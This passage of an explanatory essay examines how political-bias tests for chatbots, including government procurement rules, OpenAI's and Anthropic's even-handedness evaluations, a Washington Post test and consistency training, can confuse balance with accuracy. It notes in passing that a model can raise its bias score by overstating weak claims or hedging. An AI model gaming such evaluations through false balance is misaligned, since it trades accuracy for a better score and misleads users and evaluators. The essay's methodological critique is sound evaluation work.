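A filter may pass the paired tests but still remove more of one side's accurate pages. It is then probably responding to vocabulary or style, and the auditor should find out which feature is responsible. If that feature predicts falsehood equally well on both sides, the filter's fairness is open to debate, as with the sensational-headline filter discussed earlier. If the feature predicts falsehood on only one side, or on neither, the developer can't defend the unequal removals on grounds of accuracy.

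## Do current tests of chatbot bias separate slant from accuracy?

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's filters or raters, so most public tests of political bias examine the finished chatbot's answers. These tests mainly reward treating the left and the right similarly, which is a good standard for questions of value. On factual questions, however, a model can sometimes improve its score by giving a weak claim more credit than it deserves. One way to detect this problem in a test is to check whether a model would lose points for stating a well-supported fact that one side dislikes.

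### What the US government demands

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that US agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

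The White House budget office memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), explains how agencies must apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for a usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also request other information, including the training steps that affect factuality, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts.

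A vendor can therefore meet the minimum without disclosing any of its filters or test results. Even the longer list doesn't mention filters on training text, although an agency could ask about them as a step that affects factuality. The rule against partisan judgments depends on intent, so a developer who unknowingly trains a filter on slanted labels doesn't break it. The memo also has no rule for cases where accurate answers favour one side.

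The contract clause in the US Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) goes further, requiring that a model's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and normally recheck every year. If they don't correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment.

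Suppose an employee asks such a model whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. An accurate "no" disadvantages a viewpoint, but a vague answer fails the clause's requirement for accuracy, and the clause doesn't say which requirement takes priority. A contracting officer would probably accept the accurate answer to a question this clear. When a question is less clear, a vendor worried about payment has a reason to make its model hedge.

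### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has one neutral question, two mildly slanted ones and two emotionally charged ones. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

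The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

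OpenAI's test should rarely mark a model down for stating an unwelcome fact. The instructions don't count factual disagreement as dismissing the user, and they penalise one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist. But GPT-5, the grading model, has to judge which views are legitimate, and OpenAI checked the scores against example answers it had written itself. If GPT-5 wrongly treats a disputed left-leaning claim as settled, and the tested model has learned the same mistake, a one-sided answer will pass as accurate.

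Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair consists of requests for similar help from opposite sides, such as help with arguments about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
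|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Newer Claude models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic also measured how often models refused and how often their answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although their even-handedness scores were nearly identical. So a model can treat two sides equally by acknowledging opposing views in both answers or in neither.

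To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 score some of the same answers, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But models, like fact-checkers, can agree because they share a bias, and they can also miss the same kind of fault for different reasons. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

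Anthropic's test is more likely than OpenAI's to penalise a model for stating unwelcome facts. It pairs requests about different claims, which may not be equally well supported, whereas the paired tests of filters and raters in the previous section keep the claim and change only the name attached to it. Some requests ask the model what research backs a position or ask it to evaluate the evidence. If the research favours one side, two honest answers will differ in the strength of their evidence, and a strict grader could mark the pair down.

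Anthropic's even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy separately, although Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the leading models, differ by three points, which corresponds to only about 40 of the 1,350 pairs. If the evidence is lopsided in even a few dozen pairs, the higher score could belong to the model more willing to overstate the weaker case.

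### Thirty words per answer

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports a Washington Post test of six models on more than two dozen political questions. Answers were limited to 30 words, and a reporter recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

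OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't reproduce the findings. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way, and that Claude usually has more room for context. That's reasonable, because 30 words barely fit one argument and a reply. The instructions also called the answer an "essay", which might lead a model to argue for one side. But Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The test probably measures which arguments a model drops first when space is short, which may differ from what people see in ordinary use.

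Accuracy doesn't justify most of the one-sided answers that the Post describes. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer healthcare. Facts matter to all three questions, but answering them also requires choosing between values.

Other questions are less suitable for a test of balance. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. That answer counts as balanced under the test's scoring, although many conservatives would reject the position. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. When a question concerns a settled fact, a correct answer that favours the left counts as one-sided unless the model adds a point that favours the right.

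The scoring can also miss slant. A model that mentions both sides and then always recommends the left's policy would look perfectly balanced.

### Asking users instead

The Post took its questions from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which allowed longer answers. The researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether answers from older models seemed politically slanted. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, according to Harrison (2025). Hall told Schaul that people also preferred neutral answers to ones that matched their own party's views.

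This avoids relying on a grader chosen by the developer. Democrats saw the slant too, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican hostility to technology companies. But people can agree that an answer leans left without thinking it is wrong. If a chatbot says that humans have caused most of the recent global warming, voters from both parties may rate this correct answer as slanted because they recognise it as something Democrats say more often. Rewording the answer to seem neutral could then make it less accurate.

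### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train models to treat both sides similarly. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, focus on bias that appears only when two answers are compared. In their main example, GPT-5.5 gave two answers that could each be defended separately but together show a double standard. It produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked the same about Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

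One test measures two things across 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism. Sentiment consistency is high when the two answers match in framing and tone. Helpfulness consistency is high when the answers are direct and substantive. Both measures are needed because a model could keep its tone consistent by hedging every answer, or be helpful by enthusiastically adopting whatever slant the user requests.

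For the helpfulness measure, the judge scores each answer separately and the researchers average the scores, so the measure doesn't compare the two sides. A model that scored 100% on left-leaning topics and 80% on right-leaning ones would get the same result as one that scored 90% on both.

For the training itself, Phan and colleagues first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning "anchor" answer for each topic. Gemini then judged where the trained model's new answers fell between them, from 1 (left) to 5 (right). In simplified form:

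reward = closeness to the midpoint (3) × helpfulness

Because the two terms are multiplied, a balanced answer with no substance earns nothing. A separate set of prompts rewarded helpfulness alone.

After training on about 1,000 prompts, the small open model Qwen3-14B improved from 20.9% to 61.5% on sentiment consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. On both measures, it beat every leading model tested. GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, so the gains don't depend on Gemini judging a model it helped train. Qwen's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's even-handedness questions, which weren't used in training.

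The midpoint is a sensible target for tone but a poor one for facts. Suppose the left-leaning anchor is that humans have caused nearly all recent warming and only strict regulation can prevent disaster, while the right-leaning anchor is that most of the warming is natural and regulation would ruin the economy. A fair answer on regulation could well lie between them, but the midpoint on the cause of the warming would be that humans caused about half, which is wrong.

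Phan and colleagues say their method targets only the contested gap between left and right framings and leaves consensus positions alone. They also acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus, and that lopsided anchors would distort what the model learns to treat as balanced. The reward doesn't check facts, and the main results cover framing, helpfulness and political values but not factual accuracy. A developer who uses the method should therefore test the model on settled political claims before and after training.

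### The same models get different verdicts

Phan and colleagues tested four of the models that the Post did, and the results differ considerably.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Post) | Even-handedness (Phan and colleagues) | Sentiment consistency (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 25.2% |
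| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 40.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini are at opposite ends of the Post's ranking but nearly tie on even-handedness. Grok gave half as many purely left-leaning answers as GPT-5.5, yet it did worst on the other two measures. These results are compatible because a model might help either side equally well when asked, but give only left-leaning arguments when asked for its own short answer. An agency that accepts a single bias score from a vendor could therefore form a very different impression depending on which test the vendor chose.

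### A factual pair and a value pair

Suppose a tester asks a model to explain the evidence that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950, and then the evidence that natural causes have. An accurate first answer can cite the warming of the lower atmosphere and the cooling of the upper atmosphere, a pattern that greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. An accurate second answer has to include the fact that natural causes explain little of the warming. Because the evidence is unequal, the model could make the answers match only by understating the first case, exaggerating the second or hedging both.

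The result would be false balance, presenting two positions as similarly well supported when the evidence clearly favours one. It can hurt either side. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, and opposition to nuclear power has been more common on the left. A model that gave both sides of that comparison equal weight would be wrong in the left's favour.

Suppose a test asks for one persuasive essay for keeping the death penalty and another for abolishing it. Evidence can't settle whether some murderers deserve to die. If the model writes a moving essay for abolition but only a perfunctory list of points for keeping the penalty, accuracy doesn't justify the difference, so symmetry is the right standard.

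Even essays for and against the death penalty will contain factual claims, though not necessarily the same number. The abolitionist essay can cite the number of prisoners whom courts sentenced to death and later exonerated, a statistic with no exact counterpart on the other side. The model should put the same effort into both essays and check their claims equally strictly. A grader who demands equal amounts of evidence is applying a different standard.

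### Is symmetry still worth testing on facts?

Supporters of symmetry can reply that whoever decides which facts are settled may be biased. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, then stopped in May while investigations into the virus's origin continued. A chatbot test that exempted "settled facts" from symmetry that March could have rewarded models for dismissing a question that was still open. Requiring models to present the other side's evidence offers some protection against such mistakes.

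An answer can also be slanted without containing any false statement, and a test that only checked accuracy would miss that slant. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. Mentioning the good reception last leaves a better impression than mentioning the controversy last, although the facts are the same.

Critics of symmetry tests worry that training models to pass them could teach the models to correct fewer falsehoods, since a model that loses points for contradicting one side more often can raise its score that way. If right-leaning users bring more false claims to a chatbot than left-leaning users do, a chatbot with the same error rates for both will still dispute more of the right's claims. A test that requires equal numbers would count this as bias, and equal removal rates are a poor standard for a filter for the same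 reason. The finding that training on facts can shift reward models to the left is another reason for developers to check that they aren't removing accuracy along with slant.

One compromise is to judge neutrality by proportional coverage. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used four language models to judge encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians. They defined an article as neutral if it presents significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, without exaggerating fringe views. Under this definition, a model shouldn't lose points for giving a poorly supported claim little space.

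It is difficult to get judges to apply the definition of neutrality consistently. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. When the researchers removed the definition from the instructions for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings did not change. They took this as reassurance that the definition hadn't favoured Wikipedia. It also suggests that the judges relied largely on their own ideas of neutrality, so an instruction to be proportional may not prevent false balance.

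A more direct solution would be to match claims by accuracy, as in the experiment proposed earlier for reward models. Testers could compare how often a chatbot plainly states well-supported facts that the left dislikes with how often it plainly states equally well-supported facts that the right dislikes. They could keep using symmetrical requests for questions of value. A model that stated 95% of the facts the right dislikes but only 80% of those the left dislikes would be slanted, even if everything it wrote were true. None of the tests above reports such rates.

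By the formula in the previous section, the test would need about 430 facts of each kind to detect a difference between 95% and 90%, so the full set would be smaller than Anthropic's.
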